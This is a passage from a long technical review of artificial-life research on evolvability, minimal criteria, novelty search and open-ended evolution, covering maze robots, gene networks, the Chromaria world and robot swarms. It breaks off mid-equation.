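Lehman and Stanley repeated the drift experiment with simulated robots, whose evolvability depends on their behavior. Each robot drives through a maze under the control of a small neural network with 18 possible connections, each of which can be excitatory, inhibitory or absent. The paper gives the number of possible controllers as 38.7 million, but $3^{18}$ is about 387 million. A robot's niche is the square, on a 20-by-20 grid, where it ends its trip. Its evolvability is the number of different squares where its mutants end their trips, when each mutant has one changed connection. Parents and offspring had similar evolvability, with a correlation of 0.77. The argument depends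 on this similarity, because lineages can differ in how fast they evolve only if evolvability is inherited.

Each run began with two million copies of one randomly chosen controller, which then drifted for 250 generations. Lehman and Stanley needed a population this large because most random networks do nothing interesting. Evolvability again rose when averaged over niches but not when averaged over robots. With two million individuals, 250 generations is about 1/8,000 of the average time back to a common ancestor, so this experiment shows an even earlier stage of the spread.

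### How empty niches multiply evolvable lineages

Evolvability did rise in the whole population when niches had limited room. Lehman and Stanley returned to the abstract grid, but started with one organism and applied the limited-niche rule with a capacity of five organisms per niche. Average evolvability across all organisms now grew faster than even the average across niches had under drift. The correlation between evolvability and distance from the starting square was 0.967.

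A rough calculation for the edge of the occupied area shows why. Five organisms in a full niche have ten offspring. If their evolvability is 0.05 and they can move in four directions, each offspring has a 1.25% chance of landing in a particular empty neighboring niche, so the first founder arrives after about 8 generations. Its descendants fill the new niche in about 3 more. If the evolvability is 0.10, the founder arrives after about 4 generations. The more evolvable lineage therefore advances one niche about every 7 generations, and the less evolvable one about every 11.

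Since area grows with the square of distance, the faster lineage would end up with more than twice as many squares, each holding five of its members. It may also surround the slower lineage and leave it no room to expand. Under plain drift, a more evolvable lineage travels further but has no more descendants. Here, each niche it founds adds to its numbers, which raises the average evolvability of the whole population.

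The maze robots showed the same effect. When Lehman and Stanley limited how many robots each niche could hold, evolvability rose across all robots and was significantly higher than under drift from the 50th generation on. These runs used about 1.1 million robots in total, fewer than the drift experiment used in a single generation.

The last of the five simulations used NEAT, an established method in which neural networks gain neurons and connections as they evolve. The number of possible networks is unlimited, so Lehman and Stanley estimated each network's evolvability from a few hundred random mutations. For comparison, they ran the same process with niches assigned at random instead of by where the robot ended up. Robots with behavioural niches were significantly more evolvable after 2,500 of the 50,000 evaluations in each run. Both versions limited how many robots each niche could hold,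 but only behavioural niches made a robot that behaved unusually more likely to find space, so this advantage must account for the higher evolvability.

### Whether limited niches amount to selection

In the limited-niche models, organisms that found new niches leave more surviving children than organisms in full niches, although Lehman and Stanley describe these models as free of adaptive pressure. Evolvability is inherited and affects how often a lineage founds niches, which in turn affects how many descendants it has. Evolvability is therefore under selection in the ordinary biological sense, even though no program scores it.

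In *Reconciling Explanations for the Evolution of Evolvability*, Wilder and Stanley (2015) class both limited niches and novelty search as "divergent selection", which favours individuals for differing from the rest of the population. They contrast it with adaptive selection, which pushes a population towards a particular target. In these terms, the limited-niche models have divergent selection but no adaptive selection.

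The advantage of founding new niches disappears once every niche is occupied. Lehman and Stanley write that they would expect no rise in evolvability if all niches were full from the start. Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015), in *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution*, extended the abstract model to show what happens as the niches fill. On a grid of 401 by 401 niches, average evolvability levelled off after about 2,000 generations, when nearly all the niches were full, and then changed only by drift.

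Lehman and Miikkulainen then added extinctions that emptied all but five randomly chosen niches. The survivors' descendants spread across the grid again, and the more evolvable lineages occupied more of it, which gave them a better chance of surviving the next extinction. Average evolvability kept rising, and it rose most with the most frequent extinctions, one every 1,000 generations.

Extinctions also raised evolvability in wheeled and two-legged robots. With extinctions every 600 generations, the wheeled robots eventually occupied more niches than the undisturbed population did. Limited niches therefore raise evolvability only while some of them are empty, a condition missing from the word "inevitable" in the 2013 paper's title.

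### Evolvable individuals and evolvable populations

A population can consist of very evolvable individuals whose offspring all vary in the same ways. Wilder and Stanley therefore measured how many different forms each individual's mutants could take, and how many the whole population's mutants could take together.

Their organisms are networks of ten genes that switch each other on and off. All the genes start on, and at each step the program updates gene $i$ by

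$$S_i(t+1) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_{j=1}^{10} W_{ji}\,S_j(t) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if gene $i$ is on, and $W_{ji}$ is the strength of gene $j$'s influence on it. If the network settles into a fixed pattern, that pattern is the organism's form. If it keeps cycling, the organism counts as nonviable.

Wilder and Stanley evolved populations of 100 networks under several rules. Under static selection, a network with $d$ genes in the wrong state has fitness $1/2^d$. Under fluctuating selection, the target pattern changes every 100 generations. Under divergent selection, a network has fitness $1/2^n$, where $n$ is the number of networks with the same pattern, so a network with a unique pattern has four times the fitness of one whose pattern is shared by three networks in total. The last rule is drift, which has no selection criterion.

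Wilder and Stanley ran each rule 500 times for 2,000 generations, about ten times as long as it takes for every member of a drifting population of 100 to descend from a single ancestor. The drift results therefore describe the long run, unlike the 2013 results. To measure each individual's evolvability, they sampled 500 mutations that added or removed connections and counted the distinct patterns that resulted.

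| Rule | Evolvability of individuals | Evolvability of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent selection | highest | highest, by a wider margin |
| Fluctuating selection | second highest | equal to drift or slightly lower |
| Drift with no criterion | low | well below divergent selection |
| Static selection | low | lowest |

Drifting populations could reach more new forms through mutation than populations selected for a fixed target. This is some of the clearest support in these simulations for dropping fitness ranking. Selection for a target, whether fixed or moving, kept the population clustered in a small part of the genetic space, so its members produced largely the same mutants. Drifting networks were much more varied genetically. Each could reach only a few forms, but these overlapped less from one network to another.

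Divergent selection's lead was smaller in genetic diversity than in population evolvability, so genetic variety alone does not explain its success. Wilder and Stanley conclude that divergent selection steers populations to regions of the genetic space from which many forms can be reached. Their abstract recommends "nonadaptive mechanisms" in general, which include both drift and divergent selection, but divergent selection did far better than drift in the experiments.

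Drift may have done badly at the individual level partly because it had no criterion. About 55% of the sampled mutations in drifting populations were nonviable, compared with about 8% under all the other rules. That leaves around 225 working mutants per individual instead of 460. Under static and fluctuating selection, a nonviable network has a fitness of only 1/2,048, compared with 1 for a perfect match, but under drift it reproduces like any other network. Requiring only that networks settle would probably have reduced the share of nonviable mutations, because drift among viable designs tends to favour those with viable mutants. Wilder and Stanley did not test drift with this requirement.

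The success of fluctuating selection with individuals fits other research. A changing target favours organisms whose offspring vary, because some offspring may suit the next target. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, a study of self-copying computer programs, also found that some kinds of environmental change alter mutation rates and the effects of mutations in ways that help further innovation. Evolvability can therefore increase with or without competition.

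### The later case for divergent selection

Lehman, Wilder and Stanley (2016), in *On the Critical Role of Divergent Selection in Evolvability*, draw the stronger conclusion from this work that evolvability rises because of selection for being different, rather than drift. They argue that highly evolvable designs are rare, so a search is unlikely to find them if selection has no connection with evolvability, as is the case under pure drift. The paper presents no new experiment.

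They argue that selection for a goal does not reliably help either, because it cannot distinguish between designs that score equally well now but have different prospects. One robot might get through a maze by following a memorised list of motor commands, and another by following walls. Both score the same, but changes to the wall-follower are more likely to produce something useful. The advantage of an evolvable lineage could become apparent if both survived long enough, but selection for a score tends to remove one of them first.

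Under divergent selection, a lineage has to keep changing to stay unusual, so any trait that helps it vary spreads along with the new forms it produces. Individuals also spread out, which gives the population more starting points. The paper's example is a two-legged robot that hops and another that walks. Mutating the hopper mostly gives more ways of hopping, and mutating the walker more ways of walking. A measure of individual evolvability may score them equally and give no reason to keep both, but a population with both can reach more kinds of movement.

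Lehman, Wilder and Stanley admit that nearly all studies had measured only individuals, so the evidence for the claim about populations came largely from the gene-network experiment. Even in that experiment, drift made populations more evolvable than static selection did, and fluctuating selection made individuals more evolvable than drift did. Divergent selection was the most effective rule, but not the only way to raise evolvability.

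The 2013 results remain valid under this account, but their explanation changes, because every simulation in which average evolvability rose included what the later papers call divergent selection. The two simulations with drift alone showed no significant rise.

### Tests in other models

In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) compared novelty search with random selection and fitness-based search on a simple mathematical problem, a maze robot and a robotic arm that pushes a ball. They generated thousands of mutants from each individual and measured how much of the behaviour space the mutants reached and how evenly the mutants covered it. On both measures, individuals were more evolvable under novelty search than under either alternative. Randomly selected individuals had low evolvability, and their behaviour stayed close to that of their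 parents, even though new individuals often replaced old ones.

The advantage lasted after novelty search had explored the whole space, by which point limited niches would no longer have helped. Crowding keeps changing which areas count as novel, so selection keeps favouring lineages that can move far through the space in a few generations. When Doncieux and colleagues froze the set of behaviours used to calculate novelty, evolvability stayed low.

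Other studies have found lower evolvability under novelty search than under fitness-based search. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that the designs in those tasks were too fragile, or the populations too small, for lineages to move successfully between distant behaviours. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search (2023)* raises the concern that always choosing the most different individuals, regardless of their evolvability, might reduce diversity in the long run.

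Limiting how many organisms a niche can hold does not always raise evolvability, even when there is room to spread. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2022), in *Plasticity and Evolvability Under Environmental Variability*, modelled organisms with a preferred climate, a range of climates they can tolerate and a mutation rate, which represents their evolvability. In one version, any organism that can survive in a niche has an equal chance of reproducing there until the niche is full. This combines a minimal criterion with limited niche capacity. In a stable environment with 100 niches, the population spread widely by becoming tolerant of many climates, while mutation rates remained very low. Lehman and Stanley's organisms could not spread this way, because only mutation could take them to a new niche.

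The widely spread population was also genetically uniform. The standard deviation of preferred climates was only 0.01, compared with 0.28 when Nisioti and Moulin-Frier also ranked organisms by fitness within each niche. Since each niche has a different climate, ranking within niches can favour different organisms in different places. When they ranked organisms across the entire population, it occupied a single niche and had no diversity. Whether ranking reduces diversity can therefore depend on whether organisms compete within niches or across the whole population.

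Walsh (2026), in *Neutrally Evolving Interlocking Complexity in the Quandary Den*, compared drift with no criterion to drift under one, which the earlier studies did not do. The organisms are teams of characters in a combat game, and each gene gives one character's moves. Once a team evolves to achieve the maximum score, genes begin to appear and disappear at equal rates. In one version every offspring can reproduce, and in the other only those that keep the maximum score can.

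Walsh tested 24 sets of game rules and ran most trials with a population of one, so the results concern complexity rather than diversity within a population. Under most rules, genomes gained fewer genes with the criterion than without it. But the number of essential genes, whose removal would lower the score, was never smaller with the criterion, and under some rules it was larger.

The criterion can make genes essential even if they add nothing useful. When characters can hit their own teammates, an extra character may end the fight before some of those hits happen. Mutations can then add further harmful moves late in the sequence, because the fight ends before they affect the score. Removing the extra character would prolong the fight and let those moves hurt the team, so the criterion now prevents the removal. A pass-or-fail rule can thus produce intricate designs that work no better than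 simple ones.

All these models use random mutations, but some recent systems ask a language model to rewrite programs instead. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested what happens when such changes accumulate without selection. They took short programs for controlling an agent on a grid, had a language model mutate them 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. They counted two programs as having the same structure if they differed only in details such as which direction the agent turned. The language model's typical chain visited about 10 structures, while ordinary random mutation visited about 143. Many of the language model's chains soon ended up alternating between a few programs.

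The number of structures a chain visited depended heavily on the instruction, averaging 140 when Gurkan and colleagues asked for "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 when they asked for "a small mutation". Models also differed. One chain from Claude Sonnet 4 never left its first structure, while one from GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited 225. The study covers one small programming language. It counts forms of code, so programs with the same structure could still behave differently.

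## Experiments that vary how strict the criterion is

Walsh compared drift with and without a criterion, but did not vary how strict the criterion was. The most direct evidence on strictness comes from Chromaria, an artificial world in which the experimenter can set the criterion's strictness with a single number. Soros and Stanley introduced it in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution through the Artificial Life World of Chromaria* (2014), and Soros and colleagues used it for their 2016 study of strictness.

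### How a creature becomes a parent

Chromaria is a white square with a brightly coloured border. Its creatures have coloured bodies, and to reproduce, a creature must find ground that matches its colours and plant itself there. One set of genes determines the body pixel by pixel, and another specifies the neural network that controls the creature's movements. The creature senses a small patch of ground at its front edge and has a compass. At each time step, its network can turn it, change its speed or make it plant, which it can attempt only once.

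The program tests that attempt as follows:

1. It sorts every pixel of the body into one of eight colours (black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta).
2. It does the same for the patch of ground that the creature senses.
3. For each colour $c$, it works out the share of the body, $b_c$, and the share of the ground, $g_c$.
4. It adds up the differences:

$$D = \sum_{c=1}^{8} |b_c - g_c|.$$

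In the 2014 version, the creature passes if $D$ is less than 1. Soros and Stanley treat this as a difference of 1 out of a possible 8, or 12.5%, which is an 87.5% match in the 2016 study's terms. A required match of $\tau$ therefore means that $D$ must be less than $8(1-\tau)$.

Suppose a creature's body is 60% magenta and 40% blue, and the ground is 40% magenta, 20% blue and 40% white. Then $D$ is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8, which is a 90% match. The creature meets a criterion of 87.5% but not one of 95%.

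The test is easier than these percentages suggest. Each set of shares adds up to 1, so $D$ cannot exceed 2, and even a wholly red creature on wholly white ground counts as a 75% match. The overlap is a clearer measure. It is calculated by taking the smaller of the two shares for each colour and adding them up, and it equals $1 - D/2$, or 60% in the example. Exceeding a 95% match requires an overlap of more than 80%, exceeding 87.5% requires more than 50%, and exceeding 75% requires only some shared colour.

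A queue of up to 100 parents decides who reproduces next. In the 2016 version, it works like this:

1. The parent at the front has one mutated child, which starts life on top of its parent. The child has to move away first, because an attempt to plant in its first 25 time steps is invalid.
2. If the child fails, the program removes it. If it succeeds, its body stays on the ground for the rest of the run, and it joins the back of the queue.
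3. If the queue was already full, the oldest parent leaves to make room.
4. The parent that has just reproduced goes to the back, unless it was the oldest.

This procedure does not compare successful planters with one another. A parent keeps getting turns until 100 newer creatures have planted, so if half of all children fail, each parent gets about two turns. But a parent whose children plant more reliably will have more successful descendants. This is the hidden selection for robustness that van Nimwegen and colleagues described, and it may help explain why the planting success rate roughly doubled during the 2016 runs that had a criterion.

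The threshold stays fixed during a run, unlike in systems that tighten a percentile threshold as the population improves. The range of creatures that can meet it still changes, because every planted body becomes ground on which later creatures can plant. For example, a green creature cannot plant in a magenta and blue world until its ancestors have added some green.

### Four proposed conditions and a first test

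Soros and Stanley built Chromaria to test a theory about what open-ended evolution requires. They propose four necessary conditions and leave open whether these are sufficient:

1. Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce. Otherwise the population can degenerate into trivial behaviour.
2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting the criterion. Giraffes, for example, could not have evolved before there were trees.
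3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world. A designer who made these decisions for them would have to foresee opportunities that do not exist yet.
4. The size and complexity of individuals must have no limit in principle.

Soros and Stanley deliberately leave fitness off the list because ranking individuals could remove stepping stones. They regard fitness in nature as a by-product of the minimal criterion, which on Earth is to build a copy of oneself.

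Soros and Stanley's 2014 experiment tested the second condition. In the control runs, creatures could not sense each other, so they could plant only on the original border and background, not on planted bodies. Soros and Stanley ran five control and five standard runs in each of two worlds, one with a magenta and blue border and the other with a cyan and blue border. Each run lasted 50,000 reproductions. They recorded each creature's position at ten points along its path and calculated how much these positions varied.

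| World | Variance, creatures sense each other | Variance, creatures cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Magenta and blue | 1,579 | 625 |
| Cyan and blue | 1,273 | 380 |

Every standard run grew beyond its initial state and no control run did. But some of the gap in the table follows directly from the set-up. Creatures with fewer places to plant will take less varied paths even if evolution is equally able to produce new behaviors in both cases, and hiding the bodies also removed landmarks they could have steered by. The experiment supports the second condition for Chromaria, but it does not separate these effects.

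The standard runs in the magenta and blue world also ended up looking alike. Mostly black creatures, which were absent at the start, tended to form a ring around the middle. Dropping the ranking did not make independent runs diverge widely, at least not at this scale. The runs shared a seed creature and a border, and in this version every creature started in the middle. These shared conditions may have mattered more than chance.

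### Four levels of strictness

For the 2016 study, Soros and colleagues did 50 runs of 350,000 reproductions each. Every run started with the same seed creature and took five to seven days. Twenty runs used the original threshold of 87.5%, ten used 95%, ten used 75%, and ten had no criterion, so every creature had a child whatever it did.

Every 250 reproductions, the researchers sorted the parents in the queue into 216 bins by the proportions of red, green and blue in their bodies. They counted how many separate clusters the occupied bins formed, as a rough measure of diversity within a run. They also counted how many bins each run had visited by the end, as a measure of coverage over time.

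| Criterion | Colour overlap needed | Separate clusters, on average | Bins visited, out of 216 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (95%) | more than 80% | 1.34 | 51 |
| Moderate (87.5%) | more than 50% | 2.24 | 178.5 |
| Forgiving (75%) | any | 8.59 | 216 |
| None | none | 12.16 | 216 |

Both measures rose as the criterion loosened, until coverage reached its maximum. The number of clusters differed significantly between neighbouring levels at more than 97% of the moments sampled, so the gap lasted for nearly the whole run. Each run gave 1,400 samples, but they came from the same few populations, so they are not independent.

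The researchers judged the creatures' behaviour by watching them, and it did not follow the same steady trend. Under the strict criterion, the world filled with white and the seed's magenta and blue. Creatures evolved clear responses to these colours, such as turning left at a magenta and blue edge and then planting when they reached a white patch. Under the moderate criterion, bodies became more complex and the ground harder to read. Some creatures still steered by colour, but others ignored it, moved in a smooth arc and planted once their compass showed a certain heading.

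The forgiving criterion produced the widest range of behaviours, because the ground held many colours that were still easy to tell apart. The runs with no criterion scored highest for colour diversity, but their creatures followed simple paths that served no purpose, and many crashed into walls. In all ten of these runs, the whole breeding population eventually lost the ability even to try to plant, and the visible world then stopped changing.

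Soros and colleagues conclude that open-ended evolution needs a criterion somewhere between order and chaos, but their data show only roughly where the best point is. The loosest of the three thresholds did best on both colour measures and, by their own description, on behaviour. That suggests keeping the criterion as loose as possible without dropping it, although a threshold between 75% and 87.5%, or a different kind of test, might have done better.

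### Why colours flourished while planting disappeared

Creatures lose an ability under these conditions because mutations can break it and nothing removes the creatures that have lost it. Suppose one child in 1,000 loses the ability to plant and none ever regains it. With 100 parents in the queue, 350,000 reproductions amount to about 3,500 generations. The share that can still plant at the end is $0.999^{3500}$, or about 3%. If one child in 100 loses the ability, practically none can plant by the end. Under any criterion, however lenient, a creature that cannot plant has no children, so the damage never spreads.

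Bodies have no such weak point. A mutation that turns a creature from blue to green doesn't break anything, so colours can keep changing indefinitely. The parents' colours stayed highly varied in these runs even though planting had disappeared. The visible world stopped changing because the program adds a body to the ground only if the creature tries to plant, but the genes for colour kept mutating. "Stagnation" therefore fairly describes the creatures' behaviour and the landscape, but not the colour genes.

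The high colour diversity is surprising because population genetics predicts that a small drifting population will stay fairly uniform. The queue probably explains the difference. Every parent gets a turn to reproduce, and when no child can fail the criterion, each newcomer pushes out one older parent. Once the queue is full, every creature therefore has exactly one child before it leaves. No lineage dies out or branches, so the population consists of 100 separate lineages, each accumulating its own mutations.

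Choosing parents at random limits the variance within a population in the Wright-Fisher model. The control does not choose parents at random, so variance within the queue builds up as it would between independent runs. This makes the control more like 100 tiny populations than one drifting population of 100. If Soros and colleagues had drawn parents at random, they would probably have found less colour diversity without a criterion, and creatures would still have lost the ability to plant.

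The queue may also exaggerate the effect of strictness on diversity. A criterion excludes some colours, and it also causes lineages to die out again, because some parents now have several successful children and others have none. Both effects reduce variety, and the experiment does not separate them.

### What the comparison leaves open

The runs without a criterion differ from the others in more than the colour test. In these runs, creatures could plant in their first 25 time steps, and those that never tried to plant also had children. Soros and colleagues acknowledge that removing the criterion is not the same as setting the threshold to zero. A cleaner control would still have required creatures to move away and plant, but accepted any colour.

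The forgiving runs come close to that control, since a creature in them needed to share only some colour with the ground, yet they did not collapse. The demand to move and plant therefore seems to have kept the population working, while the colour threshold mainly determined how far bodies could vary. On this reading, strictness in Chromaria is not a single scale from too hard to too easy, because the three thresholds vary the colour requirement while the control removes the requirement to move and plant.

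No run used fitness-based search. Selecting creatures by how well they plant would also have removed those that could not plant, so the collapse is evidence for having some requirement, but not for choosing a pass-or-fail test over a ranking. The experiment also does not measure which innovations competition would have discarded.

Colour is also a narrow measure of diversity. The bins don't capture a body's shape or pattern, and two creatures of the same colour may behave differently. The number of clusters reflects how fragmented the population is more than how far it has spread, since parents that fill 20 neighbouring bins count as one cluster and parents in three isolated bins count as three. Coverage doesn't distinguish runs with a forgiving criterion from runs with none, because both reached the maximum of 216. The study judged variety in behaviour only by eye, although the 2014 paper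 had already used a measure based on paths.

All 50 runs also started from one two-coloured creature in a world with a matching border. Under the strict criterion, they hardly left the magenta and blue part of the colour space, and a seed with more colours might have had more room to vary. Soros and colleagues suggest that a designer may be able to compensate for an overly strict criterion with longer runs. If so, a strict criterion slows a population's exploration but doesn't necessarily limit how far it can get. The strict criterion may instead split the colour space into disconnected regions, in which case longer runs would not help.

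No other team seems to have repeated the strictness experiment. In the doctoral thesis *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros (2018) describes the Chromaria work as the first systematic test of such a framework in an artificial world, and says the field still lacks an empirically validated theory of what open-ended evolution requires.

### Whether open-ended evolution needs a criterion

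The most direct objection to the first condition comes from an anonymous writer on a question-and-answer site, whose answer a blog reposted as *What are the minimum conditions required for "open-ended evolution"?* (2016). The writer argues that evolution is any change from one generation to the next, and that mutation can produce change even if every individual has exactly one child. The example given is the mutation accumulation experiment, in which biologists keep many tiny lines of a species going for generations with as little selection as possible.

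That is nearly the situation in Chromaria without a criterion, and the outcome is similar. According to the answer's own source, such lines generally become less fit and more different from one another. They keep evolving, but this is hardly the kind of evolution that Soros and Stanley want to explain.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. The 2014 paper defines open-endedness as the continual production of novelty, and a population with ever-changing colours meets that definition as long as there are new colours to reach. It fails only if the novelty must also be nontrivial. But that requirement makes a rule against trivial individuals nearly necessary by definition, so an experiment can mainly show how quickly novelty becomes trivial without one. It is also unclear how demanding the rule must be. The 2014 paper says that the criterion should involve interacting with the world,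 but the blog quotes one of its authors as saying only that "it should at least be possible that some individuals do not meet" it. Almost any world in which creatures can die without reproducing would meet the looser wording.

Randazzo and Mordvintsev (2023), who simulate a world of evolving plants in *Biomaker CA*, write that it remains unclear whether the four conditions are necessary or sufficient, and that Chromaria may be too simple to reveal general trends. They still use a minimal criterion in their core experiments, where a plant must grow a flower and meet certain conditions before it can reproduce.

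Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, objects that the list does not mention cooperation or how separate individuals become parts of a larger one, as when bacteria that once lived independently became the mitochondria in our cells. Turney's list adds both and keeps differential fitness, meaning that different variants leave different numbers of offspring. The two lists are easier to reconcile than they look, because a minimal criterion also produces differential fitness: variants that fail it leave no offspring.

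A system that ranks its members and still never settles down would be a stronger challenge. *Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution in Immigration Games* (Turney, 2020) describes a possible example. The system evolves starting patterns for a two-player version of the Game of Life, in which the pattern that gains more live cells wins. Each new pattern replaces the member of the population with the worst record. Turney calls a run open-ended if the population's success against random opponents keeps rising until the run ends. This happened under every rule of the game that allowed patterns to grow.

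The runs lasted only 5,000 births, though, and Turney accepts that progress might stop in longer ones. Under three of the rules classed as open-ended, the final population won between 50% and 52% of its games against random patterns, barely better than chance. More importantly, steady improvement at a game is not the same as a continuing supply of new forms. Turney's result shows that ranking does not necessarily stop progress early, but it does not test Soros and Stanley's claim.

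Lists of this kind may also be insufficient. Taylor's *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* discusses a very simple model by Arend Hintze in which agents follow inherited instructions to go left, right or forward. A fitness function gives them more points for squares that few others visit. The agents' genomes grew steadily more complex, and independent runs became increasingly different. Hintze claimed that the model met all the requirements proposed in several earlier publications, though what evolved was unimpressive.

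Taylor replies that Hintze misread some of those requirements, and that the model can only produce more of the same because each gene has a fixed meaning and the world has no physics from which new abilities could arise. Chromaria is richer but similarly limited, since its creatures can become more elaborate but can only ever move and plant.

Researchers also disagree on which list of conditions to use. Cisneros (2023), in *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*, compares Soros and Stanley's four conditions with two other lists and concludes that the field lacks a clear notion of what makes a system open-ended. One of those lists, by Carlo Maley, requires selection and continuing new adaptive activity, which are close to what Soros and Stanley deliberately left out.

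*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) drops the requirement that the system be evolutionary. Under its definition, a system must keep producing things that are new to an observer, but the observer must also get better at predicting them after seeing more of the system's history. The paper presents this learnability requirement as a generalisation of the minimal criterion. It would rule out pure noise, which never becomes more predictable, without anyone having to decide in advance what every individual must be able to do.

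## Direct comparisons with fitness-based search and novelty search

Unlike the Chromaria study, Lehman and Stanley's 2011 maze experiments directly compare fitness-based search, novelty search and random selection. Other studies have added minimal criteria. Most of this work tests whether a method solves a task, and only some measures how varied the results are.

### The maze and its random control

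The robot in the maze has six sensors for nearby obstacles and four that detect the direction of the goal, and NEAT evolves the neural network that steers it. Fitness-based search gives a robot a higher score the closer it ends to the goal, while novelty search gives it a higher score the further it ends from where other robots have ended. In the random control, every robot gets a random score regardless of what it does.

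Lehman and Stanley used two maps with dead ends that lead close to the goal. On the harder map, the search has to pass through robots that score much worse before finding one that succeeds. They ran each method 40 times on each map, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

| Method | Medium map solved | Hard map solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Fitness-based search | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
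| Random selection | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, fitness-based search did no better than random selection, which drops the fitness ranking and puts nothing in its place. Neither did well, whereas novelty search solved the maze. On the medium maze, random selection did far worse than fitness-based search.

The random control had a protection for rare network structures that a purely drifting population lacks. NEAT groups similar networks into species whose members share their fitness, so a species' number of offspring depends on its average score, not its size. With random scores, the averages are roughly equal, so a species of 5 can expect about as many offspring as a species of 50. Limited niches would protect rare structures in much the same way.

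Lehman and Stanley also plotted where the robots ended up in a typical run. The end points were spread fairly evenly through both mazes under novelty search but clustered around the dead ends under fitness-based search. They included no such plot for random selection, so the experiment doesn't show how varied the randomly selected robots were.

How well novelty search works depends on what counts as different behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Under this description, robots in opposite dead ends counted as identical if they were equally far from the goal. Coarse descriptions did less harm if they distinguished between distant places. With end points sorted into 16 squares, novelty search took about 117,000 evaluations on average to solve the maze, compared with 35,000 originally.

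In a second task, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs per method, the best walkers from novelty search averaged 4.0 metres and those from fitness-based search 2.9 metres. More than 40% of the fitness-based runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps.

### Why novelty search covers the space

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue in *Novelty search* that in the long run the method behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. A program cannot sample that space directly because it can select only genomes, which have a complex relationship to behaviour.

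Suppose a robot can end up in any of 100 squares, and 90% of genomes leave it in the starting square. If we pick 100 genomes at random, about 90 of the robots will stay there. Sampling behaviours uniformly would instead put about one robot in each square. Drift does not correct this imbalance, so behaviours that many genomes produce remain common in a drifting population.

The 2020 experiment by Doncieux and colleagues also measured the evolvability of whole populations, by pooling the mutants of all their members. If the space of outcomes has $n$ cells and the mutants reach $n_r$ of them, the measures of reach ($R$) and evenness ($U$) are

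$$R = \frac{n_r}{n}, \qquad U = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(P, Q).$$

$P$ is the actual distribution of mutants across the reached cells, $Q$ is the uniform distribution over those same cells, and the Jensen-Shannon distance (JSD) between them is 0 when they are identical.

For the maze robot and the robotic arm, novelty search soon produced populations whose mutants could land in almost every reachable cell. Under random selection and fitness-based search, the share of cells that mutants could land in fluctuated and stayed lower. In a simple mathematical problem with only 50 cells in a row, random selection also reached the maximum, so drift may be enough when the space is small.

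Doncieux and colleagues also tried rewarding individuals for falling outside the area already explored. This sometimes widened the mutants' reach at first, but once the population arrived at the boundary of the space, the rule favoured individuals whose offspring stayed there, and the reach shrank again. Novelty search avoids this because it also sends lineages back into old areas that have become relatively empty.

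Covering a space evenly is a drawback when most of it is useless. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze so that robots could wander out of it. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference. If the area outside were 99 times as large as the maze, uniform sampling would put only one robot in 100 inside the maze.

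### Adding a minimal criterion to novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's minimal criteria novelty search combines a criterion with a reward for novelty. In 2010 they compared it with plain novelty search and fitness-based search on two navigation tasks, with 100 runs per method and up to 500,000 evaluations per run. One task was an open maze, where the criterion was to stay inside. The other had two goals, and evolution had to start from a robot that the experimenters had already evolved to meet the criterion. Minimal criteria novelty search succeeded significantly more often than either of the other two methods (p < 0.01).

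These results are good evidence that a criterion can make novelty search more reliable, but not that drift produces variety. Lehman and Stanley measured success rather than diversity, and the robots that passed still competed to be novel. Testing the criterion by itself would require runs in which passing robots reproduced at random.

The need for a seed also weakens the idea that such a search can do without an objective, because someone first had to evolve a robot for a specified purpose. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, list the need for a seed among the method's drawbacks. If nobody in the starting population passes, selection is effectively random. If the criterion is very strict, many offspring fail and the time spent testing them is wasted. Choosing a good criterion also takes knowledge of the task.

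### Robot swarms and a rising criterion

Gomes and colleagues first compared plain novelty search with fitness-based search on a task where the fitness score is not deceptive. Seven robots start far apart in a square arena and have to gather in one place. The score depends on how close they are to their common centre at the end. One version of novelty search compared swarms by the robots' average distance from that centre over time. Over 30 runs per method, this version found solutions nearly as good as those of fitness-based search.

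The two methods explored different behaviours, though. Gomes and colleagues compared them using a self-organising map, a neural network that sorts similar records into groups. About 40% of the swarms from fitness-based search fell into two groups where the robots stood still or moved about without gathering, compared with 10% of those from novelty search. Three other groups, which contained successful swarms that began by spreading out, often towards the walls, held 8% of the swarms from novelty search and 1.5% of those from fitness-based search. Going to the walls first can be a good way to meet, and cockroaches do it, but robots that have learned only the first half of the strategy score badly. Rewarding novelty preserved this partial strategy, which is the kind of stepping stone that advocates of minimal criteria want to protect.

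The experiment also included a random control, but the published results give only its fitness scores, so they don't show whether random selection would also have found the wall-following swarms.

In a harder task, the robots have to take turns at a single charging station to stay alive. Ten of the 30 fitness-based runs never did much better than a random starting population. Some settled on robots that saved energy by hardly moving, which also kept them from finding the station. Novelty search did well when Gomes and colleagues described behaviour by the number of survivors and their average energy. It did worse when they added the robots' movement and distance from the station, because those features are easy to vary without keeping any robots alive.

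To keep novelty search on useful ground without fixing a criterion in advance, Gomes and colleagues let the criterion rise. The threshold in generation $g$ is

$$c_g = c_{g-1} + \max\bigl(0,\; S\,(v_g - c_{g-1})\bigr),$$

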